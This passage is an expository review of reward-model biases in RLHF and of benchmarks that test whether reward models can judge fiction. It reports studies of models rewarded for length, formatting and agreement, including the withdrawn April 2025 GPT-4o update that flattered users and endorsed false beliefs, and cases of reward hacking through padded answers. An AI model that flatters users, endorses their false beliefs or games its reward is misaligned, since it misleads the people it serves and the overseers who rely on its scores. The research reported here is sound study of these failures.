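Measured as win rate above 50%, the length reward reproduced three-quarters of the usual gain on general questions and all of it on the other two datasets. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated judges may have been biased towards longer answers. But the judgements also depended on something other than length. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the supervised model, these won only 48% of the time on general questions, although they were longer than the answers of the model trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the trained model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptively.

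The comparisons favoured length only mildly, with the longer answer preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. The reward models favoured it much more strongly, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between length and score among answers to the same prompt. Their confidence was low on most comparisons, and the ones they learned with high confidence were mainly those in which the longer answer had won.

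Singhal and colleagues tried seven corrections, and none worked on all three datasets. A heavier KL penalty or rescaled rewards made the answers to general questions much shorter, but the judges usually preferred the answers from ordinary PPO. Penalising long answers, or leaving them out of training, often stopped the reward from rising. The best result came on the technical questions, when the researchers removed comparisons from the data until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The trained model's answers then averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the supervised model's, and the judges preferred them to those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. The same balancing made the conversations worse, and on general questions it produced a reward model barely better than chance.

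### Lists, jargon and overcorrection

Newer reward models respond to formatting and punctuation as well as length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, distinguished the preferences that reward models share with people from those they don't. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one trait at a time, then compared the choices of reward models and AI judges with the majority choice of three people. The models chose answers rewritten as lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For vague answers and for needless jargon, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the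 time.

The training data again showed the same preference, but more weakly. When only one of two answers used a list, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

Developers have since tried to remove reward models' preference for long answers, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had five reward models choose between wrong and right solutions to school mathematics problems. The right solution was either concise, at about 170 words, or padded to about 480. An older model picked the right solution more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data against verbosity, picked it less often when it was padded, and so sometimes preferred a short wrong solution to a long right one. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge,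 whereas InstructGPT tended to hedge.

### Votes on public leaderboards

Leaderboards that rank chat models by public vote have a similar problem. On the French government's Compar:IA, users type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 of these votes with a Bradley–Terry model that also accounted for each answer's presentation.

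An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other answer had 11% higher odds of winning, after controlling for length, language, other formatting and the model that wrote it. That would raise its chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 52.6%. Length raised the odds by 8% and a more varied vocabulary by 17%. Long answers also tend to contain more bold text and lists, so the effects overlap and the individual figures are rough. In a separate analysis of formatting alone, bold text and emoji both helped on writing tasks, where neither has an obvious use.

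These advantages are small in a single vote, but some models format far more heavily than others. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large 2512 from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th.

Compar:IA now adjusts for length and formatting by default, and researchers developed a similar adjustment for the leaderboard LMArena in 2024. It is unclear whether the adjusted rankings are better. Zilinskas and colleagues compared them with seven capability tests, and the ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with every test than the raw ranking did, though the differences were within the margin of error. A clear layout can be part of a good answer, so an adjustment that removes credit for bold text also removes some credit the answer deserved.

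### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The later *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and how fresh its data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes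 that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback is a plausible cause, but how much it contributed is unknown.

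Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for a while, yet the release process included no test for it. Without such a test, OpenAI had only a few people's impressions to weigh against the good results, and it decided to release the update.

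By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded from feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would treat personality faults as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the live comparisons looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned a trial phase with volunteers. It also said it was revising how it used feedback to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, and that users would be able to choose among several default personalities.

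### How a small bias grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a mild liking for agreement among the people giving feedback can become a strong habit in the model. It covers a narrow kind of sycophancy, in which the model endorses a false belief that the user has expressed.

Take one such prompt, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. Since the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), adding up the answers on each side gives

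odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × ( m_agree / m_correct )

where m_agree and m_correct are the averages of exp(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing and correcting answers.

Suppose 60% of labelers prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects them, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.4, and the reference model agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer has a reward 0.4 higher than every correcting one, the best policy agrees 27% of the time at β = 1, 36% at β = 0.5 and 93% at β = 0.1.

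Real answers vary within each group. When training has moved the policy only slightly, agreement rises if the agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a reward model that fits labelers' choices exactly, this happens when

average of log( P / (1 − P) ) > 0

where P is the probability that labelers prefer the agreeing answer, and the average runs over pairs containing one answer of each kind. Strong preferences count for more than mild ones. If labelers favour agreement by 55 to 45 in nine pairs but reject it by 95 to 5 in a tenth, the average is negative, and light training makes the model agree less. Heavier training gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few very appealing agreeable ones can reverse that result.

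To test real reward models, the researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. On those prompts, optimising harder by increasing n in best-of-n sampling led to more flattery, while on the remaining prompts it led to less.

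Labelers might favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, in the second case, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let users rate answers to their own prompts.

The algebra applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list or agreement. It would also apply to the frequent smiles in the cheerful stories of 2019.

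### Warmth and errors

Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate, even when no labeler has rewarded warmth or errors. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026; preprint 2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher used supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and asked GPT-4o to rewrite each in a warmer style while preserving its meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten replies.

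The researchers tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The largest increase was 8.6 points, on the medical questions.

The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness along with the question, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. In the paper's illustration, a user says that they are feeling down and that they think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

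Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, except for one small model that scored lower on one test. Their replies were shorter, but controlling for length hardly changed the result. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it to be, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

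Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, so a model that learns to sound kind from human writing may learn to do the same. Preference training could add to this if labelers reward warmth over correctness, but the experiment did not test that.

### Quick choices and considered ones

Readers may endorse some of these styles on reflection, meaning they would still choose them after using them for a while and learning what comes with them. Other styles win mainly because a judge sees two answers once and has to pick one.

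The French votes hint at this difference. In a user's first exchange with the two models, more bold text raised the odds of winning by 16%, but in longer conversations it raised them by only 3%. The advantage of a varied vocabulary barely changed, at 16% and 14%. Users can see bold text at a glance but have to read a response to judge its vocabulary. The comparison is suggestive at best, because users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

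Something similar happened on a larger scale with an update to GPT-4o. Users liked the model in a short trial, but OpenAI had to withdraw it after a weekend of general use. Warmth is harder to judge. Many people would, on reflection, want a sad user to get a kind reply, but few would want the reply to be wrong. A labeler who doesn't know the right answer can see the kindness and miss the mistake.

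None of these studies had the same readers choose again later, which would be the direct test. The evidence supports the distinction but doesn't show exactly where each style belongs.

### Better instructions and separate scores

One reply is that the problem comes from asking people a vague question. If labelers know what to look for and developers score traits separately, models should stop learning the unwanted ones.

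*SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models, provides some evidence for this. Its judges compared role-played replies using detailed criteria and had to justify every choice. They chose the longer reply only 51% of the time. However, the paper also attributes this result to the replies being short, so it can't be credited to the instructions alone.

Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer was always marked as worse. Average disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the reward models did about as well as before on a general test. Fein and colleagues found the pattern in a reward model's internal activity that distinguished padded from concise solutions, and removed it before the model gave its score. This greatly reduced the bias for or against length, but such a simple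 fix did not work well on sycophancy.

For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it:

penalty = β × log( m_agree / m_correct )

or zero if that is negative. In the example above it comes to 0.4, exactly the labelers' bias, and the model goes on agreeing 20% of the time. They did not train a model this way, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a score for agreement reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a policy under pressure may find endorsements too subtle for the detector to catch.

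Separate penalties can also replace one problem with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted points for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter but overconfident, and the model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Without the length penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A likely reason is that the reward model favoured confident answers as well as long ones, so once longer answers lost points, confidence was the easier way to gain them.

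Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections for biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias rather than shifted it. Most corrections are tested on a fixed set of answers, but the trained policy writes different ones. They recommend optimising at least two policies against the corrected reward, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in what those policies write.

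## Can a reward model tell good fiction from competent fiction?

Stopping a reward model from rewarding length or flattery does not show that it can predict which of two competent stories readers will prefer. If it cannot, its scores give reinforcement learning no useful target. Researchers have recently built several tests of this ability. Their results differ widely, partly because the researchers decided which story was better in different ways.

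### Votes on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post ideas for stories, others reply with stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) turned these votes into 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as the better one.

Raw votes would be misleading because stories posted earlier have more time to collect them. The researchers therefore kept a pair only if the winning story was posted later. They also required at least ten upvotes for each story and a difference of at least 25% between the two. The longer story still won 65% of the time, so they discarded pairs until wins by longer and shorter stories were balanced.

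This filtering made a large difference. Without the timing rule, a small reward model levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test pairs, even with 395,000 training pairs. Without the length balancing, it reached 70% but strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. However, the test pairs had passed the same filters, which favours models trained on filtered data.

| Judge | Accuracy on the test pairs |
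|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, untrained | 73% |
| Llama 8B, trained as a standard reward model | 78% |
| Qwen 7B, trained to name the better story | 78% |
| Generative reward model, trained to reason first | 72% |

"Untrained" here means not trained on these stories. A standard reward model outputs a single number. Training on the forum's votes raised a small Llama model's accuracy from not far above chance to above that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge. The training stories date from before 2023 and the test stories from 2023 or later, so the model was not simply remembering the test stories. This is good evidence that literary preference is partly predictable. The untrained judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

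The test is also somewhat smaller than it looks. *EnGRICH* (2026), which reuses it, notes that the 2,480 records include repeated comparisons.

### What an upvote measures

Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes can reflect social dynamics, humour, posting time or an author's reputation as well as a story's quality. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for a story of 50 words or fewer with a twist ending. In the winning story, a singer draws back velvet curtains and performs to thunderous applause, then opens her microphone and pours out the shampoo. When the researchers read 50 pairs closely, they found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour.

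They also looked for recurring features that separated winners from losers, and a simple model using 32 of them predicted the winner in 61% of unseen pairs. Introspective characters, self-referential storytelling and witty dialogue helped a story win, which the researchers take as a sign that the votes reflect writing quality. But the largest weight they list is negative, for sustained first-person narration, and that looks more like a forum's taste than a fault in the writing.

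The trained model was less accurate on five outside sets of comparisons built by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, scoring between 47% and 54% on four and 67% on the fifth. Many of those comparisons involve edited drafts of AI-written text, so they pose a different problem. Still, the 78% is best read as measuring how well the model learned what r/WritingPrompts users like.

Papers that reuse the data can omit that qualification. *UniCreative* (2026) describes the LitBench pairs as "expert-annotated", though no expert chose between them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), however, uses a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes as its standard of quality, but warns that agreement with this judge would not establish that people find a story good.

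### Trained labelers and a headline figure

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026; first version 2025) used trained labelers instead of the crowd. Its test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every prompt, and an automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or ignoring the prompt.

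Eleven labelers, each with eight hours of training, then scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. They gave a 2 to competent but predictable texts and a 3 to those original enough to publish. The researchers kept a pair if at least two of three labelers preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point and the lengths were not too far apart. Fiction is only one of the eight genres, which also include poetry, internet humour and functional documents such as product manuals.

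Standard reward models averaged 52.7% and untrained language-model judges 53.9%, while a generative reward model reached 81.8%. Ying and colleagues conclude that RLHF mainly teaches reward models to detect objective errors, and that a model may need to reason in writing before judging taste.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Standard, built for mathematics | 46.8% | 53.5% |
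| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Standard | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The headline comparison is between an average over four models and two languages and the score of one model in one language. Averaged the same way, the generative models score 64.6%, which reduces their lead over the standard models from 29 points to 12. One standard model, RM-Mistral-7B, scores 62.6% in English, as well as the 14-billion-parameter generative model. Guessing on 1,200 pairs would almost always score between 47% and 53%, so luck does not explain that result. On English fiction, RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.9%, ahead of two of the three generative models.

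The untrained judges also varied widely. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model, chose the labelers' favourite in 68.7% of English pairs, while OpenAI's o3 did so in 48.1%. Judges designed to reason did no better than the others, which is some evidence against the idea that taste requires reasoning. None of the 14 judges scored above 58.5% on English humour.

### Errors in the table

At least one row of the published results is probably wrong. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B are different models of very different sizes, yet their English scores are identical in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the other (48.0% and 49.0%). A copying error is by far the most likely explanation. Leaving out both models raises the average for standard models slightly, from 52.7% to 54.7%.

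The 81.8% matters more, but there is reason to doubt it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 59.8% for the same model on what appear to be the same English pairs. If the lower figure is right, a standard reward model has the best English score in the table. Answer order may explain part of the difference, since swapping the two answers changed this model's accuracy by nearly 12 points on an instruction-following test in the same paper.

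The headline model's score of 85.9% on English scripts is also odd. Nineteen of the 20 other models have scores that match a whole number of correct answers out of 23 pairs, such as 5 or 18. No whole number out of 23 gives 85.9%, though the score could be an average over several runs.

Some of the other striking numbers come from very small samples. Ying and colleagues stress that individual models range from 18.2% to 81.8% across genres. Both figures are scores on Chinese poetry and correspond to 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11.

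The claim that the texts in each pair are matched for length is also hard to accept. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of this gap, but the median preferred text is still 21% longer. Ying and colleagues suggest that creative work varies more in length than formulaic work. The labelers may equally have preferred longer texts, as labelers often do, and the averages don't show which explanation is right. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless describes the 263 pairs it borrows from this test as "length-matched".

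The screening also did not remove every objective fault. The scoring guide lists awkward word choice and writing in the wrong language as possible signs of a text that deserves a 1. The rejected English texts average 1.6, so some pairs probably contrast a good text with a flawed one rather than a competent one.

### Labels that begin with language models

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models only on stories. Each of its 1,133 test items has one prompt and four stories, and the reward model must give the best story the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

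People had a smaller part in choosing the best story than the phrase "human-verified" suggests:

- In 509 items, one story came from a person and three from language models. The researchers assumed that the human story was best and asked labelers only to confirm it.
- In 394 items, four language models scored four machine-written stories and largely agreed. Labelers checked the resulting order, which stood if they could not decide.
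- In 230 items, the language models disagreed strongly, so labelers ranked the stories themselves.

Only a fifth of the answers therefore began with a person's judgment. The labelers were students of English.

GPT-4o did best among existing models, at 66.3%. Reward models built for general use scored between 14.9% and 49.7%. Some did worse than guessing, which suggests that they consistently prefer some quality more common in the wrong answers. They probably prefer machine-written prose, since Xia and colleagues found that existing models did much worse when the best story was human-written.

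The researchers then trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs. Training raised the score of the Qwen3-8B version from 53.5% to 75.0% and that of the Llama 3.1 8B version from 24.3% to 61.4%. These figures are not comparable with LitBench's, because picking one story from four is harder than picking one from two. If the three rejected stories were equally weak and the usual preference formula held, 75% on four stories would correspond to 90% on pairs.

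Most of the training pairs do not record any reader's choice between two stories. In about 6,000, both stories are by humans and the more widely read one counts as better. For another 30,000, the researchers had a language model make a human story worse, for instance by weakening its ending. About 10,000 compare a machine-written continuation that drew on the human original with one that did not. In the rest, either a language model picked the better story or the researchers counted the larger model's story as better.

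The researchers had first tried a simpler approach, using the human-written text itself as the preferred continuation. The resulting reward model scored below 30%, perhaps because it learned surface signs of machine prose instead of quality. Some of that problem may remain, since the stories the Qwen version chose had more uneven sentence lengths than those marked as best. Xia and colleagues suspect that the model treats this unevenness, which is typical of human prose, as a sign of quality.

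*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) relies more on human judgment. Expert screenwriters chose one story from each of 500 pairs and wrote down their reasons, so other researchers can examine the standard they applied.

### Architecture or training data

The evidence strongly suggests that standard reward models do badly on fiction because nobody trained them on it, rather than because they output only a number. Ying and colleagues tested models built for general use or, in one case, for mathematics. LitBench trained the same architecture on stories and reached 78% accuracy. When it compared architectures on the same data, the generative model did no better than the standard one, and scored several points lower when it had to write out its reasoning first.

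*RMGAP* (2026), which tests how reward models handle varied preferences, found similar results. The best standard reward model it tested scored 67.7% on writing and 65.9% on reasoning. A generative reward model scored lower on writing (62.4%) than on reasoning (65.7%), possibly because the writing samples were long and had superficial differences that interfered with its judgments.

However, training a model on one kind of literary judgment does not make it good at others. The LitBench model scored close to chance on most of the comparisons built by Chakrabarty's team, and that team's own reward model for writing quality scored 24.0% on the StoryAlign test, slightly below chance. A fairer test of Ying and colleagues' claim would be to train both architectures on a mixture of forum votes and expert choices and then evaluate them on WritingPreferenceBench, but nobody has yet done this.

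### When researchers drop disagreements

All three tests leave out pairs without a clear winner. LitBench drops close votes, WritingPreferenceBench requires a majority and a gap in scores, and Xia and colleagues dropped 91 items on which their labelers were unsure whether the human story was best. Tests do this because they need an answer key, and a pair that divides readers evenly has no right answer. Even a model that perfectly predicted every reader's preference would get half of such pairs wrong.

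Dropping the pairs on which readers split makes the score less noisy, but it then covers only the clear cases. Suppose readers broadly agree on 60 pairs in every 100 and split evenly on the other 40. A model that is right on 80% of the clear pairs scores 80% on the filtered test, but would score 68% on all 100, because it would match readers only half the time on the split pairs. Accuracy on the filtered test therefore measures agreement with the majority where one exists, not the chance of pleasing a particular reader. If four readers in five prefer the winning story, even a model with perfect accuracy disagrees with the fifth.

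The filters are also less strict than they sound. If three labelers never call a tie, at least two always agree, even on a pair that would divide readers at large evenly. The label on such a pair depends on which three people judged it. Requiring a gap in scores removes only some of these pairs.

Filtering out pairs that divide readers can remove the most interesting fiction. The filter drops a strange story that half its readers love and half dislike, but keeps a pleasant one that nearly everyone slightly prefers. LitBench filtered its training pairs this way, so its reward models had little divisive work to learn from.

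### Criteria that people can write down

Spangher, Huang and colleagues describe another test in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026), which examines how much of a literary preference can be put into words. They gathered judgments that people had already made, including votes on stories and jokes, magazine picks, awards and book deals, and compared two ways of predicting them. In the first, a language model applied written criteria to each text, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud. In the second, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model directly on the texts and outcomes.

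The researchers scored each method by the chance that it ranks a successful story above an unsuccessful one. For votes on r/WritingPrompts, 144 written criteria reached 0.67, and the researchers estimate that adding more would hardly help. The trained model reached 0.79, or about 0.74 after they corrected for misleading cues, so it had learned something about the forum's taste that the criteria missed. This is a problem for the rubrics that developers now use as rewards, because training on a rubric doesn't encourage a policy to keep qualities that the rubric leaves out.

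The researchers tested both models on sets of stories, most of them written by language models. The criteria-based model favoured rising stakes, payoff and dialogue, while the trained model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. No readers judged these stories, so the experiment shows that the two standards differ but not which is better.

On best-of lists of stories, written criteria predicted experts' choices as well as the trained model did. For crowd-rated stories, they accounted for only 57% of what the trained model could predict, compared with about 85% on r/Jokes, where the criteria included misdirection. Across the fields in the study, expert selections were often the hardest judgments to predict by any method, so the result for best-of lists does not mean that expert taste is easier to capture.

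### Choosing among one model's stories

During RLHF, a reward model has to rank stories that the policy has just written, and these tend to resemble one another. Most of the evidence above comes from comparing different human authors, different language models, or people with machines, which is easier.

LitBench's human study comes closest to testing whether a reward model can tell good fiction from competent fiction. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model, which had 78% accuracy, to select the highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. From a pool of 46 crowd workers in the United States and Britain, 10 to 13 judged each pair. The workers preferred the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time.

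This result is weak support for Fein and colleagues' claim that the model generalises to new stories. The best and worst of 64 should be the easiest pair to tell apart, yet readers chose the story that the reward model ranked last more than 40% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, 56.4% corresponds to a gap of only 0.26. If there was one pair for each prompt, the study had about 400 to 520 judgments, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation but too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The 56.4% also measures something different from the 78%, since it is agreement with individual readers' choices rather than with a forum's total votes.

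StoryReward's results are more encouraging but harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 prompts, and people ranked them. When StoryReward's pick was compared with another reward model's, it was the lower-ranked story less than 30% of the time. This shows that StoryReward picks better than the other models, several of which did worse than guessing on the main test, but it doesn't show how close its picks came to the readers' favourites. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that StoryReward lagged on test items where language models had written all four stories, and suggest that picking the best of several similar machine-written stories remains difficult.

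This difficulty is likely to grow during training, as it did with summaries in 2020. Once a policy has learned to write competent fiction, its reward model will increasingly have to compare stories of similar quality, and the tests tend to leave out such comparisons.

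## Training language models to write jokes and stories

A reward model can misjudge many pairs of stories and still be useful, because random errors partly cancel out over thousands of training updates. The most important test is whether people prefer what a model writes after being trained with it. Researchers have tested this on cartoon captions, stories and greetings, and one group has instead trained a model to imitate good writers.

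### 250 million ratings of cartoon captions

The New Yorker runs a weekly contest in which readers submit funny captions for a cartoon. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released eight years of public ratings from the contest, with more than 250 million ratings of over 2.2 million captions. It also used the data to train models to write captions, and compared PPO, DPO and best-of-n sampling.

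"Humor in AI" concluded that RLHF and DPO both have limitations on creative tasks. Training with PPO raised the reward but lowered the win rate, the same over-optimisation found in the 2020 work on summaries. Even GPT-4 and Claude, among the strongest models of the time, wrote worse cartoon captions than the top human contestants.

The researchers used GPT-4 both to choose the training settings and to judge the trained models' captions, so the win rates measure success with a judge that had already influenced the training. Claude 3 Opus, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, was the only model whose captions people judged. Crowd judges preferred its captions to human entries 34% of the time, and expert judges did so 1.6% of the time.

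The dataset, despite its size, was probably not enough because it covers so few cartoons. A weekly contest produces only about 400 cartoons in eight years, and the dataset has roughly 5,500 captions per cartoon and over 100 ratings per caption. The ratings show precisely which captions the public liked for those cartoons, but a model has only about 400 pictures from which to learn what makes a caption fit. InstructGPT's labelers, by comparison, ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. A caption that is funny under a drawing of a dog in a boardroom may make no sense under one of a desert island. A reward model that hasn't learned how captions relate to pictures might still learn that popular captions are short, and PPO would then train the language model to write short captions that aren't funny.

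Newer work has made more progress on judging captions than on writing them. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) broke the understanding of humour into three components, including the model's grasp of the picture, and worked on each. After a small amount of training on human preferences, the model ranked captions about as well as human experts. Each test question used two captions from different tiers of a contest's final ranking, which are easier to rank than two good captions. A better judge could supply a better reward, but researchers would still have to train a policy on that reward and ask people whether its jokes were funny.

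### Quality and constraints in one reward

People who ask for a piece of writing often set rules for it, such as a word limit or a required opening. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tencent, gives the example of an advertising slogan for extreme sports equipment that must start with X and have no more than 15 words. A reward model gives 9.0 to a slogan that breaks both rules, starting with "eXperience" and having 16 words, and 8.9 to one that follows them.

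Their reward model learned from 200,000 examples in which people picked the better of two responses. RLMR, short for reinforcement learning with mixed rewards, adds another language model that turns the request into a checklist and passes a response only if it meets every item. A response that fails loses points before GRPO compares it with the rest of its group. The penalty is large enough to put even the best failing response below the group's average:

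penalty = ( n × (m + γ) − sum of all scores ) / ( n − k )

Here n is the number of responses, k is the number that fail, m is the highest score among the failures, and γ is how far below the average a failing response must score. In the paper's worked example, three responses score 8, 8 and 3, the second fails the check, and γ is 1. The penalty is (3 × 9 − 19) / 2 = 4, so the scores become 8, 4 and 3, with an average of 5. Training now makes the second response less likely, even though it tied for the highest quality score.

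A simpler method is to average the quality score and the pass mark with fixed weights. Suppose three of four responses fail, with quality scores of 9, 5 and 1 out of 10, and the one that passes scores 2. If a pass counts as 1, a failure counts as 0 and the weights are equal, the averages are 0.45, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.60. The failing response that scored 9 is above the group's mean of 0.34, so training makes it more likely. RLMR prevents this, but when only one response passes, RLMR always puts it above average, however badly written it is. In this example, training would make the response that scored 2 more likely.

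The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba, after training on 8,739 prompts.

| Reward used in training | Writing score | Wins against reference answer | Checkable instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 3.9% | 83.4% |
| Writing reward only | 7.05 | 8.0% | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 1.2% | 82.8% |
| Fixed average of both | 7.13 | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 11.6% | 86.7% |

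Claude models, not the model that supplied the reward, judged the results in the first two columns. The reference answers were demanding because human experts had chosen each as the best of six leading models' responses. RLMR did better than the other methods but beat the reference only slightly more than one time in ten.

Liao and colleagues also checked for reward hacking. The model trained only on the writing reward earned the highest reward, but its responses grew to over 1,400 tokens on average and it followed instructions less well. RLMR kept length under control. But a policy can also raise its reward with clichés or overwrought prose, which neither a token count nor a checklist would detect.

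The human evidence for RLMR is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Annotators compared responses to 200 prompts, with ties allowed. They preferred RLMR to the writing reward alone in 45.5% of cases and to the fixed average in 33.5%. The abstract reports a win rate of 72.75%, which the paper does not explain. That figure would match 291 of the 400 comparisons, perhaps those that RLMR won or tied.

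These judgments were also largely about usefulness. In the preprint's scoring guide, Liao and colleagues base overall performance partly on how much editing a response needs. A response that needs changes to no more than 10% of its text gets 4 out of 5. One test prompt asked for a doctor's reply to a grateful patient, with exact opening and closing sentences. The model trained on the writing reward wrote a warm letter without the required opening and got 3 points. The model trained on the fixed average included both sentences but put formulaic text between them, and got 2. Such results show that models trained with RLMR write usable documents, but they are much weaker evidence about whether those models write good fiction.

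### A reward model that gives reasons

*Rewarding Creativity*, the Alibaba study that had screenwriters judge stories, presents RLCS, a system that continues a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what happens next. The reward comes from a generative reward model that compares two continuations on qualities such as coherence and originality before choosing one.

To train this judge, the researchers started with more than 4,000 pairs of stories. A professional screenwriter had chosen between the stories in each pair but had given no reasons, so Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis and a verdict for each pair twice, with the order of the stories swapped the second time. The researchers kept about 1,400 pairs on which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice, and used the analyses for supervised fine-tuning.

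The researchers ran a round of GRPO on the remaining pairs, which Gemini had judged wrongly or inconsistently, and on added pairs where several language models had agreed in both orders. The judge received a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Its verdicts eventually matched those of screenwriters on 68.3% of test pairs, compared with 54.1% for a standard reward model of the same size.

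This kind of training can be unstable, and a policy may collapse onto a few patterns or exploit flaws in the reward. To counter this, RLCS weights each reward by the model's confidence, measured by the entropy, or spread, of its token probabilities. An output counts as confident if its entropy is no higher than the batch median.

| Verdict | Confident | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.5 | +1.5 |
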